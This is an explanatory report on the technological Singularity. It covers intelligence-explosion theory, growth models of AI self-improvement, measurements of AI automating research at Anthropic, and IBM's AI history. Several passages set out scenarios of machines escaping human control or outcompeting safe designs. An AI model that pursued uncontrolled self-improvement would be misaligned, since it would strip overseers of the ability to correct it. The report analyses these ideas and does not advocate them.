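# Technology companies and the Singularity: IBM, the AI laboratories and their founders

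## What the Singularity is and which companies are involved

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people make technology change faster than people can predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, when no machine came close to it. Today a handful of large companies train the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders say they want to build machines far more intelligent than any person, and a few said in 2026 that the Singularity had begun.

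The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed it for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, only faster. Three later writers gave the word its current senses, which differ from one another.

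### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good put the machine's value at a million times that, but did not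 know whether it would be positive or negative.

Good had described the intelligence explosion in an IBM research report six years before the paper that made it famous. The report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), was the text of a lecture he gave in December 1958 at the company's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM printed it the following June. Good said that a good enough machine might cost $100 million and could then design a better one, which would lead to an "explosion". He thought that whether people got a utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled things, so the important step was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also worried about speed, because he guessed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near a critical size, which would leave only a short interval between having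 no good machine and having a great many. He favoured the AI programs that people were then writing for ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen that interval and give people time to adapt. Most of the lecture concerned perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and IBM's sponsorship does not mean that the company endorsed the ideas at the end of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this kind of loop to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he co-founded. The loop explodes if each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each sets off only half an improvement, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the original step. If the average is 0.9, the total is still limited to ten times the original step. Above 1, only physical limits stop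 the growth. People who doubt the explosion often think the average is below 1, or will drop below it once the easy improvements run out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was less interested in the mechanism of the Singularity than in its effect on forecasting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he described it as a point "where our models must be discarded". He had noticed that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future". He thought superhuman minds might arrive in any of four ways: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between person and machine so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before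 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

Vinge credited Good with recognising the possibility of runaway growth in machine intelligence, but faulted him for not pursuing its consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that nobody could prevent its development, because every advance in automation brings so large a competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. If engineers built in rules strict enough to make a machine safe, he expected it to be clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Vinge was discussing governments and humanity at large, but the argument fits rival companies at least as well.

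Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later took a job at Google, gave the idea a date. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, starts with exponential growth and how badly people judge it. He describes a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees them covering less than one percent of the water, thinks it is safe to go on holiday, and comes home to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. Kurzweil holds that the rate of technical innovation doubles every ten years. That makes ten doublings in a century, a factor of 1,024, which is roughly why he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. Since the curve is smooth, one can read dates off it. He expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and he put the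 Singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite during the Singularity, with no mathematical break, and that the change will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. He expects most people to merge with their technology and become far more intelligent along with it, whereas Good expected machines to leave human intelligence behind.

A variant of Good's argument leads to a literal singularity, in which quantities go to infinity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supposes that each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. By an outside clock, the generations take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many generations fit inside four years, and both speed and intelligence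 pass every finite level. Chalmers points out that physics rules this out, but he thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. If it isn't, the process could go a very long way before it stopped.

A person can hold some of these views without the others, but their strong forms more or less contradict each other. In the same Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends the historical trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. That person contradicts Vinge, who holds that nobody can forecast past that point, and also Good, because machines that design machines would not follow a trend set by human engineers.

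Chalmers defends Good's argument at length and thinks philosophers were wrong to ignore it, but he does not trust the predicted dates. He thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, so hardware trends were a poor guide, and he believed that most neuroscientists found Kurzweil's timetable for copying the brain too optimistic. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100. That was before anyone had built a large language model, and his dates may well turn out too late, but Good's argument does not depend on them.

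### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Companies mostly describe their aims in terms other than "Singularity", such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, and companies define it differently, so one executive can announce that AGI is here while another says it is years off. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

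AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction. RSI is a newer name for Good's loop, and in the usual account it takes AI from AGI to superintelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. It need not be an AGI, and it stops being a frontier model when enough better ones appear.

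Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive before long (within centuries), AI more intelligent than any human soon after (within decades), and superintelligence soon after that. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A laboratory that could build a superintelligence but declined to, or that persuaded a government to forbid it, would be a defeater, so someone can accept every step of the argument and still think the outcome depends on what a few boards of directors decide.

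The stages don't have to come in order. A system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at many other things could start improving its successors before anyone had a full AGI. Self-improvement could also be gradual, with people handing over the work of designing AI a little at a time.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides Good's loop into three parts: better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. AI will probably take over the software work first, and delays there are shortest because the only wait is for a new model to finish training. Chip production comes last and is slowest because it requires building factories. If software improvements are too weak to sustain an explosion alone, improvements in chips might add enough to start one. On this account,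 a company can matter to the Singularity without training a frontier model.

### Who counts as a Singularitarian

In this report, the Singularity view is the belief that a Singularity is likely within decades or sooner, which a person can hold with dread. A Singularitarian also believes that the Singularity is desirable and works to bring it about well.

The emphasis on action comes from Yudkowsky. The word "singularitarian" had earlier applied to anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it to mean someone who thinks the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He offered a rough scale, on which a person who helps when the occasion arises scores 25 percent, one who looks for occasions 50 percent, and one who plans and creates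 them 80 percent. Kurzweil uses the word much more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. His definition would include many people who are worried about the Singularity and are working against it.

Yudkowsky added a condition that is hard to reconcile with business competition. A Singularitarian must want the Singularity for all of humanity and count another person's success as their own, so someone who would regard a Singularity as a failure because a rival brought it about does not qualify, however hard they work for one. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to hasten the Singularity. Within a year he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned to the problem of making it so.

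### The companies

IBM, led by chief executive Arvind Krishna, sells business software, mainframe computers and consulting. It has done AI research for seventy years but has never had a Singularity programme, which makes it a useful contrast to the younger laboratories.

OpenAI, under Sam Altman, sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and access to the models behind it. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, sells its Claude models, mostly to businesses. Elon Musk runs SpaceXAI, which grew out of his company xAI and makes the Grok models.

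Google and Meta pay for their AI work largely with advertising revenue. Google, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai, also sells cloud computing. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, chairs the laboratory. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own models. Mark Zuckerberg founded the company and still controls it.

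Microsoft and Nvidia are important mainly as suppliers. Microsoft, under Satya Nadella, sells software and cloud computing, and its money and data centres supported much of OpenAI's growth. Nvidia, under its co-founder Jensen Huang, designs and sells the chips that developers use to train most frontier models.

There are three questions to ask about these companies. The first is which of their products and research could feed an intelligence explosion, and which companies pursue AGI, superintelligence or RSI on purpose. The second is how to interpret their work. On a support reading, what they do and say helps to bring about the Singularity, whatever they intend. On a resistance reading, their interests will lead them to delay, contain or prevent it, because a company that loses control of its product has little left to sell. The third is how their actions compare with their promises. Most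 of these companies have made public commitments about safety, and in 2026 some of their leaders called for limits on the systems they were building.

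## Which technologies bear on the Singularity

A technology bears on the Singularity if it does at least one of four things: (a) it adds general ability to machines, (b) it lets machines do the research that improves machines, (c) it supplies a scarce input to either, such as chips, or (d) it raises human intelligence directly. The first three are the ingredients of Good's intelligence explosion, and some of Vinge's routes to the Singularity involve the fourth. The maker's intentions don't matter, because a company can sell something that speeds up the Singularity even if its managers think the idea is nonsense.

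The word "general" in AGI excludes machines that are far better than people at one task but no closer to doing the rest. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has been able to recall more facts than any person for at least a decade, and that Excel solves complex financial equations instantly, yet nobody describes either as AGI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was equally narrow.

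### Six hard cases

A recommendation system, the software that picks the next video or advertisement for a user, fails the test if judged only by its function, which is to predict clicks. It also helps sell the advertising that funds AI research at Google and Meta. But if money counted as a scarce input, every profitable business that invests in AI would pass, and the test would exclude almost nothing. It makes more sense to count only inputs that a rich company can't quickly buy more of. By that standard, a recommendation system can even slow AI research, since it uses chips that could train models.

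AI chips are the clearest example of a scarce input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from mid-2026, names chip manufacturing, the growth of electricity grids and the connections between chips as things that might limit AI progress more than intelligence does. Forethought also describes chips as part of the feedback loop. It is less clear whether a particular chip counts, because that depends on its use. A chip that runs a customer-service chatbot earns money but isn't being used for research, though its owner could use it to train the next frontier model a week later.

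A data centre bears on the Singularity if it trains frontier models, but not if it only runs payroll software. Outsiders usually can't tell how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and building new models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report this division.

A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. It meets the condition about research more directly than anything else on sale, because much of AI research is programming, although exactly how much is uncertain. Most buyers use coding agents for other work, such as building a shop's website, but an AI laboratory can use the same product to build its successor.

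A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, and some can also send signals back. An interface that lets a paralysed person type restores an ability that other people already have, so it doesn't raise human intelligence in the relevant sense. An interface that gave its user a better memory or quicker reasoning than any unaided person has would qualify. The word "directly" matters here, because without it a notebook would qualify too.

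A quantum computer uses quantum physics to solve certain kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules, that ordinary computers can't. This isn't general ability, and developers train frontier AI models on ordinary chips. Quantum computers would become a scarce input to AI if somebody showed that they could train it more cheaply, or if their simulations led to much better chips. For now they don't bear on the Singularity, and a company that invests heavily in them is betting on something else.

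A technology can pass the test and still contribute very little. How much these technologies matter depends on whether the loop of AI improving AI speeds up or slows down as it runs.

### A growth model of the loop

Economists' mathematical models of technological progress have a counterpart to Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Let A be the level of AI software, roughly the amount of useful thinking that a fixed stock of chips can produce. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in step with A. Improving the software then speeds up further progress by adding research effort, but also slows it down by using up the easy ideas.

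The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. One would expect λ to be below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The letter β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find: each doubling of A divides the speed of progress by 2^β. Put together, these give

percentage growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

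where c is a constant that sets the starting speed.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. When A doubles, the extra effort makes progress 1.62 times as fast, while the harder ideas divide its speed by 1.41. Progress is therefore 1.15 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. The intervals add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, by which time A has passed every finite level. Chalmers's example, in which each interval is half the one before, is the same model with λ−β = 1.

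Swapping the two values makes λ−β = −0.2, and each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last. AI keeps improving forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, and there is no explosion. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes 12 months.

| λ−β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
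| 0 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 20 years | 101 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. The three cases eventually diverge widely, but they look similar at first. The first two doublings take 22 months if λ−β is 0.2 and 26 months if it is −0.2, so people living through the first two years could easily mistake one case for the other.

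The equation does not include computing power, which researchers need to run experiments that test their ideas about AI. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might be waiting to run experiments. Each new model also takes time to train. λ and β do not have to stay constant either, so an explosion could begin and then stall after a few doublings, well short of any physical limit.

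In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), some of the first outside evidence on these questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used it to reconsider each link of the loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

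Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability recently produced a large rise in useful labour. Chips matter most for the link from labour to total effort. He notes that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and a shortage of computing power has not prevented this. That rules out the strongest bottleneck view, which he has seen economists endorse, that faster labour makes little difference unless computing grows faster too. A bottleneck could still appear later, which he always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in very large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might never discover them.

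He changed his mind only a little about the link from effort back to capability. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and may just have been an easy improvement to make. He now thinks an explosion is more likely, but that it could still go either way.

Estimates differ widely on how much research labour must speed up to double the overall pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about Anthropic's Mythos model from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's estimate. The company had said that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold speed-up of research labour. The author guesses that fivefold would be enough, and understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting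 group, to imply about eightfold.

These figures imply rough values of λ if the number of chips stays constant. If multiplying labour by n doubles the speed of progress, then n^λ = 2. Fortyfold gives a λ of 0.19, eightfold gives 0.33 and fivefold gives 0.43. An explosion needs β to be smaller than λ, so on Anthropic's estimate it could happen only if ideas got harder to find very slowly. These values are weak evidence, because the estimates describe people who work faster with AI's help, whereas the model assumes that AI has replaced them, and none of the three estimates measures β.

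### How much of the loop exists

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of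 the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The doubling time used to be seven months. A self-reinforcing loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would more spending or better training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some reason to suspect the training methods, because the three measures on which it finds acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately worked on both, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement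 learning.

The time horizon also should not be treated as the A of the growth model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks which take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

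METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, which is the bigger worry. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was only about 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges possible objections, for instance that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some tasks people give to AI at work are impossible. METR would probably expect a gap in this direction, since it warns that its tasks resemble what a new hire could do without background knowledge, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Although time horizons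 are good evidence that models are improving quickly, they are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's week a model can take over.

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it uses AI in its own work. Before it launched its coding agent in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its main codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80 percent. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, the share was over 90 percent in September.

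The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by the third quarter, according to the same filing, over 45 times as much. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies, using assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time coding, and that every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and meetings. Even if coding became instant, they would have only twice as much time for the other work, and so could finish only twice as much code. An eightfold rise must mean that the other work has sped up too, or that much of the new code is of a kind nobody would previously have bothered to write. Anthropic reports some code of this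 second kind. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to a long-neglected class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Broader measures give smaller numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR was less sure of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold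 for automated research. Its separate assessment of the situation in October suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anyone outside the company has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads, as opposed to helping with. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published by the technology site Engadget, reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Some error in the ratings wouldn't erase such a steep rise, but the 26 percent figure could easily be wrong.

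Some of the company's experiments show more clearly which parts of research AI can do. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model sped the code up about threefold on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't carry over to real training runs, but the comparison with people on the same task is fair.

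In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open AI safety problem, the question of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. There is a gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and the score measured how much of it the researchers closed. Two people closed 23 percent in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

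Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestion better than the researcher's move 64 percent of the time. This comparison favored Claude because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

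METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgement, is further evidence of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

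AI research is not yet fully automated. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that people still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure, although investors have begun to fund new companies that aim to automate AI research. People also review code, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of it.

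Anthropic argues that this remaining human share may matter less than it seems. Brilliant ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Research judgement might also turn out to be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Both points are plausible, but Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If setting directions and checking results made up 5 percent of the original work and stayed at human speed, research could never go more than 20 times as fast as before, however good AI became at the other 95 percent. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but the runaway growth in the model requires machines to take over the last 5 percent as well.

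## IBM's AI research and its view of the Singularity

IBM has tried to advance these technologies without aiming at a Singularity for longer than any other company. Its researchers have worked on learning programs, language and chips since the 1950s, while its managers have mostly told customers that computers are tools and will remain tools.

### Checkers, Dartmouth and the retreat of around 1960

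Arthur Samuel, an engineer who joined IBM in 1949, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. On each turn it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a sum of features, such as the number of pieces and the room to move, each multiplied by a weight. If a position scored well at first but badly after the program looked further ahead, the program changed the weights to bring the first score closer to the second. It practised against a copy of itself with fixed weights, and when the learning version won, the copy received its weights. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than he was.

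Good's loop requires a machine that gets better at designing machines. Samuel's program did get better at checkers, but that didn't help it learn faster, because only Samuel could change the learning method, and he had also supplied the list of features.

Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM manager who designed the company's 701 computer, helped found AI as a field. In 1955 he, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon proposed the workshop held at Dartmouth College the following summer. One of the seven topics in their proposal was self-improvement. They thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that some schemes for this deserved study. Self-improvement is also the central idea of the intelligence explosion, which Good described in a paper ten years later.

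Rochester mainly wanted to know whether computers could be original in solving problems. At IBM his group simulated networks of artificial neurons. He also supervised Samuel's work and two programs that did not learn from experience, Alex Bernstein's for chess and Herbert Gelernter's for geometry. Bernstein's program picked the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four half-moves ahead, so it compared 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions and took about eight minutes per move. Gelernter's program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove and used a diagram to discard plainly false steps.

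Several histories of AI report that IBM then backed away from the subject. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes Pamela McCorduck's account in *Machines Who Think*, in which shareholders asked IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives feared that customers would find thinking machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a campaign describing the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what it was told. Daniel Crevier's history of AI gives a similar account, and a 1999 history by the US National Research Council mentions an internal IBM report from around 1960 that recommended ending broad support for AI.

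The retreat probably happened, but the story simplifies it a little. The historian Ensmenger (2010) traces IBM's efforts to reassure the public back to the early 1950s, before Bernstein's program existed. A popular book of 1949 had called computers "giant brains", and magazines were running articles on whether one could replace an office worker. IBM helped with *Desk Set*, a 1957 film comedy about a computer that arrives in an office. The campaign didn't end the unease, since *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) still opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

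IBM did not stop all the research either. Samuel stayed at the company until 1966, although the NCCU article claims he left for its competitors in Europe. IBM's journal published more of his checkers results in 1967. In 1959, at about the time its sales staff were supposedly most nervous, IBM had also printed Good's lecture about an "explosion". IBM most likely stopped backing AI as a programme and stopped advertising it, while a few researchers carried on.

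Samuel believed something close to the sales slogan. In the journal *Science* in 1960, he answered the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned that learning machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. That position is odd, because his own program could beat him at checkers. He presumably meant that the program had learned by rules he wrote, which is true, but writing the rules didn't mean he could predict its moves.

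### From Deep Blue to Watson

IBM's most useful contributions to today's AI may be two research projects that few people outside the field remember. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a statistical problem, in which the computer estimates how probable each word is given the words before it. Developers now train large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, on much the same task. In 1992 IBM's Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a neural network that reached nearly the level of the best human backgammon players by playing against itself. DeepMind later used related methods for the board game Go. Jelinek wanted to transcribe speech and Tesauro wanted to study learning, but their methods could matter to a Singularity whether or not they believed in one.

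The chess computer Deep Blue was far more famous but contributed much less to general AI. It ran on chips that could only play chess and examined about 200 million positions a second. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, it reviewed every possible move and picked the best using a rating system that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had devised. It lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in 1997. Engineers and grandmasters improved it between matches, mostly by hand, so it was less able to learn than Samuel's program of forty years earlier.

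People easily misjudge machines, as Kasparov did with one of Deep Blue's moves. He could not make sense of a sacrifice and took it for a sign of human intelligence. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, later explained that it was a glitch. The team had installed a safeguard to keep Deep Blue playing if it could not determine the best move, and in this case it had moved at random.

In 2009 an IBM team under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly nine trillion connections, more than a cat's cortex has. It ran on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, hundreds of times slower than a real brain. Many news reports took the announcement to mean that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland on an IBM machine, called the claim a hoax. He objected that the simulated neurons were far simpler than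 real ones, points that only added up their inputs.

The numbers were accurate and the simulation was a feat of computing, but Markram's assessment of it was right. Nobody knows in enough detail how a cat's neurons connect, so the team estimated much of the wiring from general statistics about brains. The simulation couldn't see, hunt or do anything else a cat does. Kurzweil's forecasts rely on comparisons between computers and brains, and this episode is a reason to be cautious about them, because a computer can match a brain's size without having any of its abilities.

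Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against two of the show's best players. It searched a stored library of about 200 million pages for hundreds of possible answers to each clue. Many separate programs then scored the evidence for every candidate, and Watson combined the scores using weights it had learned from old questions. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the top answer was high enough. It could make strange mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" in the final round of the first game.

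IBM expected to turn its Watson technology into a large business and started with medicine. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on treatment and shelved it before doctors used it on patients. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

In Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, a June 2026 interview, Arvind Krishna, chief executive since 2020, says that IBM went wrong by building one monolithic product when customers wanted parts they could build with, and by choosing perhaps the hardest industry. He adds that no one at IBM sold to doctors or dealt with the drug regulator.

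Krishna maintains that Watson's technology was sound and that IBM failed only in how it sold it, which seems generous. In The Verge's December 2025 podcast interview, *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, he says himself that the AI of that period was "bespoke and fragile". A company might need 30 or 40 PhDs and 40 or 50 engineers for six months to build a system for one task, and much of the work had to be redone when the data changed. Watson could not handle many tasks after a single training run, as an LLM can, and better selling would not have fixed that.

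### Chips modelled on the brain

Modha's team went on to build chips. An ordinary computer spends much of its time and energy moving data between memory and processor, whereas a brain stores and processes information in the same place. TrueNorth, which IBM presented in 2014, had a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, with memory beside each group of neurons. A neuron sent a signal only when its input passed a threshold, so most of the chip was idle at any moment. It used about 70 milliwatts, a small fraction of what an ordinary processor needs. Developers had to train a network on other machines and then adapt it to the chip. Most of the field was moving towards a different kind of network, and TrueNorth remained a research chip.

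IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip dropped spike-based signalling but kept the memory on the chip. IBM reported that, on a standard image-recognition test, NorthPole did about 25 times as much work per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with comparable manufacturing technology. It can run models but not train them. It holds only 224 megabytes, so even a small language model has to be spread over many chips, and a frontier model would need many more.

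A chip that runs AI models but doesn't train them can still contribute to an intelligence explosion. Once AI agents do research, running more of them adds researchers, so a much cheaper way to run them would help supply a scarce input to research. NorthPole could have that effect only if somebody manufactured it in huge numbers and made it work with the largest models.

### IBM's business and its quantum computers

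IBM had revenue of $67.5 billion in 2025, according to CRN Asia's *IBM CEO on how AI will ‘surpass the boldest expectations’* (2026). Its AI business is growing but still a small part of that. Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*, puts it at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in early 2026, about 6 percent of the 2025 total.

Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", meaning that it does not compete to supply the large general-purpose models that others build on. IBM does train its own family of models, Granite, but they are mostly small and it gives them away. It sells software that connects models to a company's data, assigns each job to a model and keeps records for regulators.

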